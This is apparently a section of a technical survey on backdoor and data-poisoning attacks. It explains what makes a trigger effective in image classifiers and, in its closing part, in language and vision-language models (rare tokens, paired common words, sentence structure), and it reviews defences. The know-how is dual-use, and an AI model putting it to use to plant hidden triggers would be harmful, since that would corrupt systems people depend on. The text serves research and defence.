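A larger trigger on a larger picture can tolerate more variation. *Trembling triggers* (Pasquini and Böhme, 2020) studies a face-recognition network that other researchers had poisoned and published. The network distinguishes 2,622 people, and its trigger is a coloured square that covers part of the picture at 70% opacity. Those researchers had computed the square's pattern from the network itself, so this is not plain data poisoning, and the results may not hold for an arbitrary mark.

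The unaltered square worked on 89% of photographs of people the network was trained to recognize and on nearly all of 1,000 photographs of other people. Pasquini and Böhme then distorted the square by increasing amounts before adding it to the photographs.

Moving the trigger or covering part of it reduced its success the most. Shrinking the square reduced success much more than enlarging it, while sharpening or softening it had almost no effect. Covering the inner part or the upper left reduced success more than covering the same number of pixels at the edge or the lower right, so the network relied on some parts of the pattern more than others. Higher contrast, higher opacity and a shift towards the middle of the picture made the trigger stronger. Every distortion that reduced success below 50% was visible.

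Eight volunteers then held a printed version of the square next to their faces in front of a webcam and moved it into the same positions. The printed square worked about as often as the digital one, although the network's confidence was generally lower.

A similar test on a network that estimates age showed that a success rate can include errors the trigger didn't cause. The attack succeeded less than 85% of the time with the full trigger, and the rate never fell below 40%, even when the researchers covered the trigger completely. The original network had been right only about 55% of the time, and after poisoning almost all of its errors went to the target label, so nearly half of the apparent successes had nothing to do with the trigger. Researchers should always report the success rate alongside the rate for the same pictures without the trigger, especially when clean accuracy is low.

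### Different pixels, one feature

Some attacks change different pixels in every picture and still work. In most of them, the attacker applies the same rule each time:

$$x'=g(x,k)$$

Here x is the original picture, g is the method of altering it, and k is a secret that stays the same. When the trigger is a white square, k is the square and g pastes it onto the picture, so the altered pixels are always the same. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called SSBA, in which g is a neural network that hides a short text k in each picture as a faint disturbance. The disturbance depends on the picture, so no two poisoned pictures share a pattern of pixels. When Wang and colleagues use green glasses as the trigger, g is an image editor and k is the instruction to add them.

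The recurring element in these cases is a response inside the network. The attack works if some internal feature reacts to nearly all the altered pictures and to few clean ones. A network that has learned to recognise glasses already has such a feature. It has to develop one for hidden text, which should take more examples or more freedom to adjust its parameters.

The results of Abad and colleagues fit this account. They took networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and, in most cases, retrained little more than the last layer. With 2% of the training set poisoned, a patch reached 99% success, SSBA at most 90%, and a warping attack called WaNet at most 59%. With 0.5% poisoned, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%. A network might learn the SSBA and WaNet triggers more easily if all its layers were trained, as Abad and colleagues found for patches.

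WaNet also uses counterexamples. It warps and relabels 10% of the images, and applies a noisy warp to another 20% but leaves their labels correct. This should discourage the network from treating every distortion as the trigger.

### 34% or 95%

A feature can appear in every poisoned image and still be a poor trigger if clean images have it too. Its association with the target label is

$$s=\frac{n_t}{n_t+n_o}$$

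where n_t is the number of training images that show the feature under the target label, and n_o is the number that show it under other labels.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are poisoned and show strangers in sunglasses, labeled with the target person's name. Another 198 photographs, or 2% of the 9,900 clean ones, also show sunglasses, and the target is in none of them. Then 100 of the 298 photographs with sunglasses have the target label, so s is 34%. If the poisoned photographs instead all show one unusual pair that appears in only 5 clean photographs, s for that pair is 100 out of 105, or 95%.

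Neither figure is a success rate. If 34% of the photographs with sunglasses have the target's label, the network need not output that label 34% of the time, because it also uses the face and everything else in the picture. Both figures can describe the same 100 photographs, depending on whether we count all sunglasses or only the unusual pair. If the network can tell that pair from the others, the attack may succeed almost every time.

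In the experiment with ten volunteers, the sunglasses backdoor almost always worked, even though perhaps only about half of the training photographs showing glasses of any kind had the target label. About 143 poisoned photographs showed sunglasses, and about 128 of the 428 clean ones showed eyeglasses if the three volunteers who wore them did so in every clean photograph.

These shares still matter because they indicate how strongly the clean data contradict the trigger. In the example, training rewards the network for ignoring sunglasses and going by the face on 198 photographs, and for doing the opposite on only 100. To bring s to 95% for sunglasses in general, the attacker would need 3,762 poisoned photographs, more than a quarter of the enlarged training set. With the unusual pair, 100 are enough. But even at 34%, sunglasses are a strong clue to the target's name. If the target has 50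 clean photographs, 1.5% of the whole set carries that name, so the name is more than 20 times as common among photographs with sunglasses.

A feature that every clean image already has is useless as a trigger. Abad and colleagues put black squares in the corners of handwritten digit images, where the background is already black, and the attack mostly failed, though white squares in the same corners worked. If 1% of such a dataset were poisoned with black squares, about 11% of the images with a black corner would have the target label, compared with 10% without poisoning.

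A very strange object would keep s high, but Wenger and colleagues point out that the trigger object should also be common enough not to attract attention, so the best choice is something unusual that nobody would question.

### A white mask or a black one

A trigger can be associated with the target label before the attacker poisons any data. *Color Matters* tests this with masks and sunglasses that differ only in colour, using an image editor to add each accessory in black or white to the same original photographs. The task was again to classify hair colour in federated learning, this time with ten participants. Two were malicious, and each had a trigger in 300 of its 1,000 photographs. Together, these triggered photographs made up 6% of all the training data.

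The table gives mean success rates and standard deviations. In the version with filtering, the server rejected suspicious contributions, and the attackers used the extra loss terms described earlier for the sunglasses trigger in federated learning.

| Object | True hair, target label | Black, no filtering | White, no filtering | Black, filtering | White, filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Black, "blond" | 84.7 ± 11.1% | 91.7 ± 2.1% | 71.8 ± 35.5% | 86.1 ± 11.1% |
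| Mask | Blond, "black" | 99.9 ± 0.3% | 91.3 ± 4.2% | 99.8 ± 0.4% | 95.5 ± 0.8% |
| Sunglasses | Black, "blond" | 87.9 ± 4.4% | 94.1 ± 2.3% | 90.1 ± 2.6% | 96.9 ± 2.2% |
| Sunglasses | Blond, "black" | 96.6 ± 1.4% | 93.0 ± 1.1% | 97.7 ± 1.2% | 94.9 ± 1.2% |

White worked better when the target label was "blond", and black worked better when it was "black". The differences range from about 3 to 14 points, and some are smaller than the spread between runs, most obviously for the masks with the target label "blond". But all eight comparisons point the same way, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if colour made no difference and the comparisons were independent. They share photographs and so are not fully independent, which makes a chance result more likely than that, but the pattern is probably real.

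Part of the effect may come from the accessory's colour rather than the poisoning. A white mask might make black hair look slightly lighter to any network that classifies hair colour. Testing the same masks on an unpoisoned network would settle this, but the study doesn't report those results. Either way, a fair comparison of two triggers has to match their colours or try several target labels.

### Blur, compression and noise

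Resizing images before training may erase a trigger added at full resolution. Shrinking a square photograph from 3,000 to 224 pixels across by averaging combines about 180 old pixels into each new one, so a single bright pixel practically vanishes, while sunglasses remain visible but smaller.

Pictures can also lose quality later, when someone uses the trigger. Wenger and colleagues degraded only their test photographs. They blurred them with increasingly wide filters, up to a setting of 40 on pictures 224 pixels across, compressed them more and more heavily, and added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 60.

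The two largest objects, the sunglasses and the bandana, held up best. For some of the smaller ones, such as stickers and tape, attack success and clean accuracy fell roughly together. Blur removes fine detail first, which is plausibly why large, plain shapes last longer. Some smaller triggers are still good enough, since an attacker needs the trigger to last only as long as the system works.

Ordinary compression seems to matter little for a trigger that is already strong. When Pasquini and Böhme tested pictures without first saving them as JPEG files, the attack's success rate changed by no more than about one percentage point in most cases. They did find a trace of compression in how the square's position affected the attack. Success rose slightly whenever they shifted the square sideways by a multiple of 8 pixels, which is the size of the blocks into which JPEG divides a picture.

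### On the face and off it

Earrings were the only worn object that clearly failed in the test with ten volunteers. Wenger and colleagues considered size, appearance and location as possible reasons. Size was unlikely to be the reason, because the face tattoos were about as small and worked well.

To test location, they used an image editor to move the earring to different angles and distances from the centre of the face. For each position, they trained three networks with different target people. The attack succeeded less often as the earring moved outwards. They then compared earrings, bandanas and sunglasses on and off the face, moving the bandana and the sunglasses down to the neck.

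| Object | Network | Success on face | Success off face | Clean accuracy on face | Clean accuracy off face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | VGG16 | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| Earrings | ResNet50 | 98% | 58% | 85% | 88% |
| Earrings | DenseNet | 100% | 86% | 93% | 63% |
| Bandana | VGG16 | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
| Bandana | ResNet50 | 99% | 88% | 100% | 66% |
| Bandana | DenseNet | 98% | 95% | 94% | 64% |
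| Sunglasses | VGG16 | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | ResNet50 | 100% | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 95% | 100% | 98% | 82% |

Editing itself can't explain the pattern, because the earrings did better when they were edited to appear on the face, while the sunglasses and the bandana mostly did worse when they were edited to appear off it.

The researchers also made class activation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to a network's answer. For a network with an earring backdoor, the maps highlighted the face, whether or not the person wore earrings. A network that identifies people by their eyes, nose and mouth gives little weight to objects at the edge of the picture, even ones that appear in every poisoned photograph.

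DenseNet looks like an exception because the off-face triggers worked 86% to 100% of the time, but its clean accuracy fell to between 63% and 82%. Wenger and colleagues think both results have the same cause. The network makes little use of the earring, so it learns from the poisoned photographs as if they were mislabelled faces with no trigger, and links the target's name with features of those faces. It then gives that name to people without any trigger. With clean accuracy at 63% and most errors going to the target, perhaps a third of ordinary photographs would count as "successes".

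Pasquini and Böhme's square worked better on pictures where it did not touch the face, but this difference reflects the network's difficulty with small faces. The faces in those pictures were smaller, and even the original network often got them wrong. The difference grew when the researchers removed the square completely, so it is not evidence that the edge is a good place for a trigger.

### Size and position across datasets

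Faces are unusual because they all have the same layout. Abad and colleagues tested square patches more broadly, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). They varied the square's width (4%, 6% or 8% of the picture), its colour, its position (the middle or one of the corners) and the poisoning rate (0.5% to 2% of the whole set). They trained more than 10,000 poisoned networks.

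The researchers found no position or colour that was best in every case. On the digits and CIFAR-10, small squares generally worked better in the corners, since a square in the middle covers part of the object. On TinyImageNet, the attack generally worked only when the square was in the middle. The researchers note that objects in TinyImageNet are less often centred, which may explain why the middle works there but doesn't explain why the corners fail.

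Colour could determine whether a small square worked as a trigger. On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the training set poisoned, the smallest white square worked almost 90% of the time on one network, while a black square of the same size in a different corner worked about 10% of the time.

The trigger's size affected the attack's success more than the poisoning rate did. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poisoning, widening a black square from 6% to 8% of the picture raised the success rate on one network from 40% to more than 90%. Comparing size with poisoning rate is reasonably fair here, because the square's area and the poisoning rate each varied by a factor of four. With the largest squares, adding more poisoned images often made almost no difference.

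Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, found that the trigger's position hardly mattered. They used small networks on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing, with square triggers 4, 8 or 12 pixels across. When the poisoned images had wrong labels, 300 of them in a training set of 50,000 (0.6%) were enough for 100% success in all four positions and at every size. Size and position made a noticeable difference only with 25 poisoned images.

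The smallest of these squares covers 1.6% of the picture, more than twice the area of the largest that Abad and colleagues used, which may be why it was so reliable. The result is consistent with the sharp drop that Li and colleagues saw when they moved a square by two or three pixels, because they moved it after the network had learned its place. Koffas and colleagues kept the square in the same place in training and testing, so the network could learn any of the four places.

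## Why training turns a recurring pattern into a backdoor

If 500 pictures labelled "bird" have a white square in one corner, the square helps predict the label, just as wings and beaks do. The training algorithm can't distinguish the two kinds of clue. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that a defender who has only the data can't separate triggers from ordinary features either, without assuming something about natural images or the attack.

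### Hats and tennis balls

Many defences use an idea from robust statistics and treat poisoned examples as outliers. If a statistician knows that most of the data follow a bell curve, for example, they can look for points that don't fit it, but nobody has a comparable description of what a collection of photographs should look like.

Khaddaj and colleagues give two examples from ImageNet. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. In the other, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a small tennis ball to a test picture made a classifier label the picture "tennis ball".

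Two collections of pictures of cats in hats could be identical even though an attacker added the hats in one and the cats' owners added them in the other. A detection program given only the pictures and labels must return the same result for both, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm. To do better, it needs an assumption, for instance that triggers are small or that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

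### How strong a feature is

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains cat ears". Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with the feature when exactly k training images have it, leaving the tested image out of training. The output here is the margin by which the model prefers the image's label in the dataset to the alternatives. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

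$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

A model learns a good deal about a rare dog breed from one more picture of it, but very little from one more picture with grass in it.

One experiment measured the strength of a trigger by putting a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set (500 images), relabelling those images, and training 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The more poisoned images a half contained, the larger the margin on other poisoned images, while the margin on clean images did not change. A random half contains 250 poisoned images on average and rarely differs from that by more than 30, so the experiment shows the trigger's strength only for training sets with about 250 poisoned images.

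The formal assumption compares the trigger with every other feature that appears in the same number of training images, p. For some share c of those images (one half in this experiment) and some positive gap δ,

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(cp)\ \ge\ s_{\text{other}}(cp)+\delta$$

They justify this by arguing that an effective attack must raise the margin from a low value without poison to a high value with p poisoned images, so the gain per image must be large somewhere in between. They also argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the attacker's.

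Adding one more poisoned image may have little effect at cp, the average number of poisoned images in a random subset. This happened in one experiment, where 5% of the training set was poisoned and a random half contained about 1,250 poisoned images. These were enough for the model to fully learn the backdoor, so the measured strength, which is the effect of adding one more, was practically zero. The estimated strength ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers switched to random subsets of 30%, with about 750 poisoned images each, this rose to 99%. In the other seven experiments, it was at least 97% without changing the subset size.

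### Removing the strongest feature

That check used the true list of poisoned images, which a defender doesn't have. To find them, Khaddaj and colleagues approximate the model's output on an image z as a sum of weights, one for each image i in the training subset S′:

$$f(z;S')\approx\sum_{i\in S'}w_{z,i}$$

The weight w_{z,i} estimates how much training on image i raises the margin on z. Poisoned images raise one another's margins, so they form a group with large weights between its members. Finding the best group exactly would take far too long, so a program starts from a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this raises the total weight between its members. It repeats the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. Images that often appear in the resulting groups get high scores. The researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in the experiment that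 had caused trouble) and trained a new model on the rest.

The table shows accuracy on test images with the trigger in four of the eight experiments. Low accuracy means the attack works. The last column shows results for a rival method by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve a model's performance on clean ones.

| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Strongest feature removed | Rival method |
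|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 85.1% | 86.2% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 12.9% | 83.1% | 85.8% |
| Correct labels, distorted images, 5% | 41.9% | 84.8% | 86.1% |
| Correct labels, undistorted images, 10% | 52.1% | 84.7% | 71.3% |

The paper defines the rates as shares of the whole training set, although in the last row this would mean that every image in the target class had the trigger.

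In all eight experiments, removal brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. It also lowered clean accuracy from about 87% by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The rival method did slightly better in the six experiments with wrong labels or distorted images, and worse in the two with correct labels and undistorted images, where its assumption is doubtful.

Removing poisoned data takes a lot of computation. Each experiment needed 100,000 trained models, which is feasible for small networks on small pictures but not for large ones. Removal also discards clean data. When 1.5% of the data is poisoned, removing 10% throws out at least 4,250 clean images.

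### A trigger that is not the strongest feature

All eight experiments used standard attacks like those Gu et al. and Turner et al. introduced. The researchers did not test removal on the hats, so it is uncertain how well it works against semantic triggers.

Encouragingly, the method found the trigger even when the attack was weak. With distorted, correctly labelled images at a rate of 1.5%, the attack lowered accuracy on triggered images only from 86.9% to 75.6%. A trigger can evidently fail most of the time and still be stronger than other features with equally few examples.

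Jeans are a harder case. In the experiment by Wenger and colleagues, they often failed as a trigger even with a fifth of the training set poisoned, so the gain per poisoned picture must be small. An ordinary feature with as many examples, such as a common kind of guitar, could easily be stronger, and the method would then remove pictures of guitars. Khaddaj and colleagues would reply that the guitar is the better trigger, which is consistent with their definition, but removing those pictures doesn't help the owner of a model that misclassifies people in jeans.

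### Room for a second rule

A model can learn a trigger only if it has spare capacity beyond what its real task needs. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, call this memorisation capacity. They consider two classes, a correct rule h\*, and a learner that picks from a family H the rule with the fewest training errors. They also require that the trigger not change an input's true class.

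The memorisation capacity is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs, X₁ to X_k, that the family can label arbitrarily without harming the real task. For every choice of labels b₁ to b_k, there must be a rule h in H with

$$h(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1$$

where D is the distribution of clean inputs. The second condition means that h still labels ordinary inputs correctly.

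Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists if the capacity is at least one, counting only sets of inputs that the available triggers can produce. If it is zero, no attack meets their definition of success. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k triggers at once, each with its own label. When an attack exists, a sufficient number of poisoned examples is of the order

$$m\sim\frac{V+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

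Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the trigger may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the family of rules is. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula, so the poisoned share can be arbitrarily small if the clean set is large enough. This fits the attack by Chen and colleagues, who needed only 57 poisoned faces among 600,000. But V is very large for a modern network, so the formula would not have predicted a number as low as 57.

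For a linear classifier, if inputs have d dimensions but the clean data vary in only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. A digit image has 784 pixels, for example, and any pixel that is always dark is a spare dimension. With enough spare dimensions, even a random pattern works as a trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know the clean data. When the clean data fill a whole convex region, a linear classifier through the origin has zero capacity, because any change to the boundary that accommodated a trigger would mislabel some clean inputs.

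The impossibility result counts an attack as successful only if the learned rule fits every training example and the backdoor does not lower accuracy on clean inputs. It therefore does not rule out an attack that lowers clean accuracy by even a tenth of a percentage point. The capacity also does not measure how readily ordinary training will find the second rule.

Manoj and Blum also show that, under certain conditions, filtering out the poison and training a model that resists it are nearly equivalent problems. They assume the defender knows which changes to an input could be triggers. This is a strong assumption, and it fits Khaddaj and colleagues' claim that a defender has to assume something.

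### Which direction, and how far

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* asks which triggers work best. A trigger here is a fixed shift η, which the attacker adds to a share ρ of the inputs before relabelling them. If the trigger is long enough compared with the distance between the two classes in its direction, the expected losses on clean and triggered inputs satisfy

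$$R_{\text{clean}}\le\frac{r}{1-\rho}+K\left[\frac{q}{1-\rho}\right]^{a},\qquad R_{\text{trigger}}\le\frac{r}{\rho}+K\left[\frac{q}{\rho}\right]^{a}$$

The quantity r is the model's ordinary error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, which normally shrinks as the dataset grows. K and a are constants that depend on the loss function. The trigger affects the formula through q, the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured in the trigger's direction. When q is small, clean and triggered inputs hardly overlap.

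Suppose the clean data are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in the trigger's direction. For a trigger of length 4, q is about 32%, and for length 8 it is about 5%. Halving the standard deviation has the same effect as doubling the length. For normally distributed data, the best trigger of a given length therefore points in the direction in which the clean data vary least.

The trigger must also be long enough, and its squared length has to grow in proportion to ln n, where n is the number of training examples. Going from ten thousand examples to a hundred million doubles ln n, so the trigger has to be about 1.4 times as long. The required length grows because the researchers count an attack as successful only if its error shrinks as fast as a clean model's when training data is added. But if the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger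 in that direction is enough.

The simulation had two classes of points in a plane, with 100 training points and a poisoning rate of 20%. Triggers worked best when they pointed in the direction of least variation. But this was also the direction perpendicular to the line between the classes, so the simulation doesn't show which of the two properties mattered.

When they raised the pixel values of a square patch on CIFAR-10 images from 15 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, the attack's success rate rose from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy rose from 90% to 93%. They also found that image warping and two other subtle attacks change low-variance dimensions relatively more than a patch does, and took this as evidence that those attacks are more effective. This conclusion seems doubtful, since Abad and colleagues found that networks learned a patch much more easily than warping.

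### When a stronger trigger backfires

In the patch experiment, the trigger was equally strong in training and in use. An attacker often can't arrange that. For example, a sticker on a stop sign can only be so large, but the attacker can put any trigger in the poisoned training images. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when the training trigger grows stronger and the trigger in use stays the same.

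In their model, each input x belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1. It follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The attacker takes a share ρ of the whole training set, all from class −1, adds αv to each input and changes its label to +1. The vector v has length 1 and gives the trigger's direction, and α is its strength. The learner fits a linear classifier θ by minimising

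$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i\,x_i^{\top}\theta\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the second term, the regularisation, keeps the weights small. The classifier answers +1 when the score xᵀθ is positive.

The trigger alignment h(α) is the expected value of vᵀθ, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger's direction. A test trigger of strength α_test raises an input's score by α_test·h(α). For the squared loss, L(t) = (1 − t)²/2, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, Flynn and colleagues find that in large datasets

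$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2},\qquad \alpha_{\text{peak}}^2=\frac{B}{C}$$

The constants are

$$A=\tau\rho\,g_v\big(1+2\tau(1-\rho)g_\mu\big),\quad B=1+\tau g_\mu,\quad C=\tau\rho\,g_v\big(1+\tau(1-\rho)g_\mu\big)$$

with g_v = vᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹v and g_μ = μᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹μ. The number τ corrects for limited data and approaches 1 when there are far more examples than dimensions.

When α is small, the numerator dominates and h grows with the trigger, but when α is large, the α² term in the denominator dominates and h falls.

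In the simplest case, the data vary equally in all directions (Σ = I), μ has length 1, λ = 1 and τ = 1. Then g_v and g_μ are both ½, and B is 1.5. At a poisoning rate of 5%, C is 0.025 × 1.475 ≈ 0.0369, so the peak is at α² ≈ 40.7, or α ≈ 6.4. At 20%, C is 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14, and the peak is at α ≈ 3.3. These strengths are in standard deviations of the clean data.

The table shows the alignment for several training strengths. It also gives the test strength needed to push half of the class −1 inputs over the boundary, calculated from the paper's formulas.

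| Training strength α | Alignment, 5% poisoned | Test strength needed, 5% | Alignment, 20% poisoned | Test strength needed, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 9.5 | 0.110 | 1.9 |
| 3.3 | 0.085 | 3.6 | 0.196 | 1.2 |
| 6.4 | 0.104 | 3.0 | 0.159 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0.086 | 3.7 | 0.100 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.060 | 5.3 | 0.063 | 4.5 |

An attacker whose sticker has a strength of 3 should therefore not train with a trigger of strength 20, even though the classifier would fit those training examples easily. Suppose the trigger has to raise the score by 1 to fit the poisoned labels. A trigger of strength 6 does this with a weight of about 0.17, and one of strength 20 with a weight of 0.05. Once the examples fit, the loss no longer pushes the weight up, and regularisation keeps it small. A sticker of strength 3 then raises the score by 0.5 if the training trigger had strength 6, but by only 0.15 if it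 had strength 20.

If the attacker can use the same strength in both places, the gain in score is α·h(α) = Aα²/(B + Cα²), which keeps rising with α. This is consistent with the patch experiment, where stronger was better.

Chen and colleagues did the reverse, training with weak triggers and testing with strong ones. This worked for the cartoon overlay but mostly failed for reading glasses. Perhaps the glasses were too far below the peak, but those experiments can't show whether that was the reason.

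For other common losses, including the logistic loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment still peaks at a finite trigger strength, but they don't give an exact formula. They also find that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. The classifier can easily fit a strongly marked example using the trigger alone, so the example distorts the rest of the classifier less. Accuracy improves this way only when data are limited enough for random errors in the weights to matter.

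### Directions in which clean data barely vary

The trigger's direction affects the formula only through g_v, and h increases with g_v. The largest value of g_v is 1/(λ + τσ²), where σ² is the smallest variance of the clean data in any direction. As in the earlier analysis, training keeps the weight small in directions where the clean data vary a lot, because any weight there adds noise to the scores of clean examples.

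In the example above, with 5% poisoned and a training strength of 1, the alignment is 0.057 when the variance in the trigger's direction is 0.1, 0.032 when it is 1, and 0.013 when it is 4. When the training trigger is very strong, its direction hardly matters, because g_v appears in both A and C and nearly cancels.

Flynn and colleagues tested their theory on the airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10. They put a 2-by-2-pixel patch in the top left corner of some airplanes and labelled these as automobiles, poisoning 5% of the training set. A linear classifier with logistic loss behaved much as the theory predicted. They then trained a ResNet-18, a deep network to which the theory doesn't apply, on 25 random splits of the data. As the training trigger got stronger, the network's clean accuracy also rose, and its attack success rate peaked and then fell. The test trigger changed each colour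 value by about 37 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the strongest training trigger by about 110.

To test how the trigger's direction affects the attack, they tried 20 patterns in place of the patch, chosen so that the clean images vary more along some than others. The attack worked best with the patterns along which the images vary little.

So the backfiring is not limited to linear classifiers, but the check on a deep network covers only two classes and one poisoning rate, and its test of strength uses only one small patch. With ten classes or a trigger that varies from picture to picture, the peak might be elsewhere or too flat to matter.

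Low-variance patterns in natural images are presumably fine-grained and rapidly varying, so blur or printing would easily destroy a trigger made from them, and a frequency detector would probably catch it.

### From pixels to rare features

None of these theories was tested on sunglasses, smiles or green cars, so applying them to such triggers is inference. Making a car green does not change an image's pixel values by a fixed shift. But *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* allows the inputs to be a network's internal representation of the image, where a feature such as "wears sunglasses" may correspond roughly to a direction.

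Suppose a feature shifts the representation by b and appears in a share f of clean images. Ignoring all other variation, the variance in the feature's direction is b²f(1 − f). This is about 0.02b² for a feature in 2% of clean images and about 0.22b², eleven times as much, for a feature in a third of them. A rare feature therefore lies along a low-variance direction and should make a better trigger than a common one. This is consistent with the results for lookalike objects and ordinary smiles.

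The theory also suggests that exaggerating the trigger during training could weaken the attack. If an attacker trained a face-recognition network on extremely wide grins and then used a normal smile to activate the backdoor, the network might give the smile too little weight. Han and colleagues used equally wide smiles in training and testing, so their results don't show whether this happens.

The analogy is limited because both theories assume a constant shift in the representation, whereas real glasses shift it differently in each photograph. A network trained from scratch also changes its representation while it learns the trigger, and may create a direction for the trigger that a clean network would not have.

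### Poisoned examples are often easier to learn

The theories describe the model at the end of training, but in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues studied how it changes during training. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set with nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned examples separately. In every case, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. For six of the attacks, it was almost zero after two passes. The loss fell faster for attacks with higher success rates and higher poisoning rates.

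The likely reason is that one simple link between trigger and label fits all the poisoned examples, while clean images of a class vary and some are hard to learn. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn would need more poisoned examples or work less well.

The gap varies between attacks. Of the three slower ones, one is a clean-label attack that adds regular stripes, and the other two work on the network's internal representation. The researchers also trained without random cropping or similar changes because these weaken backdoors, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary training.

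Discarding the examples with the lowest loss is unreliable for other reasons. The curves are averages, and some poisoned examples still have a high loss. Two of the attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples, so a filter that misses a few dozen may not stop them. After about 20 passes, many clean examples also have a low loss.

Li and colleagues therefore widen the gap. Whenever an example's loss falls below 0.5 early in training, their method reverses the direction of learning for that example to push the loss back up. Clean examples tend to stay near the threshold, while poisoned ones drop below it anyway. The method then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the rest of training, it raises the loss on the set-aside examples and lowers it on all others, so that the model unlearns the link between trigger and label.

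None of the nine attacks used a worn object or a natural feature of the scene as the trigger. A distinctive pair of sunglasses is probably easy to learn, like a patch. Jeans are probably harder, so pictures poisoned with such a trigger could have as high a loss as difficult clean ones and be mistaken for them. Clean pictures could also be mistaken for poisoned ones if they share a rare feature that is easy to learn. If every picture of one unusual bird shows the same bright red crest, the loss on those pictures may fall as quickly as if someone had added the crest as a trigger.

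## Words, topics and objects as triggers in language and vision-language models

The text counterpart to the bright corner pixel is a string of letters that nobody would normally type. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker can pick a token that rarely appears in clean text. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, gives "tq", "cf" and "mn" as examples. If a classifier that labels texts positive or negative has learned "tq" as a trigger for "negative", adding "tq" to a favourable text changes its label to "negative".

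Ordinary words can be triggers too. Lyu studied networks with attention heads, which set how much weight each token gets. In one clean sentence, a head gave most weight to "brilliant". When the trigger word "entirely" was added, the weight shifted to it.

### Common words, sentence structure and style

A common word such as "entirely" would often set off the backdoor by accident if it were the only trigger. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, avoid this by requiring two common words in different parts of the prompt, much as other researchers required two objects in one picture. In a task about emotions, the model answered "joy" when "instantly" appeared in the instruction and "frankly" in the message. With poisoned examples equal to 3% of the original training set, the attack always succeeded on the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B,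 and incomplete triggers set off the backdoor at most about 2% of the time.

That 3% does not include the counterexamples, which contain only one of the words, or both in the wrong places, and keep their correct answers. Huang and colleagues use seven kinds of counterexample and, by default, add as many of each kind as there are poisoned examples. For a training set of 16,000 messages, this means 480 poisoned examples and 3,360 counterexamples. Their attacker trains the model and can easily add this many, but someone who contributes only a few messages cannot.

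A fixed phrase or sentence can also be the trigger. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, compared several text triggers on OpenFlamingo, a model that answers questions about pictures. Poisoned examples made up 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, which is used to adjust an already trained model, and the attacker's chosen answer was "banana".

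| Text trigger | Length in characters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted characters | 6 | 4.8% |
| Inserted characters | 12 | 54.4% |
| Fixed sentence | 12 | 51.3% |
| Special symbols | 6 | Over 99% |

Liang and colleagues think the symbols work so well because they are rare in the training data. This fits the earlier results on rare features, but the attack also optimises its symbols against a model, so rarity may not be the only reason.

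A trigger based on sentence structure needs no fixed words. The attacker rewrites the poisoned sentences to share a grammatical pattern, such as an opening subordinate clause. "The film is dull" might become "When you finally see it, the film is dull". Synbkd, one of the attacks Lyu tested on text classifiers, works this way. Lyu also added a term to the training loss to concentrate the model's attention on the trigger. This made nearly all the tested attacks more successful, but only an attacker who controls the training can do it.

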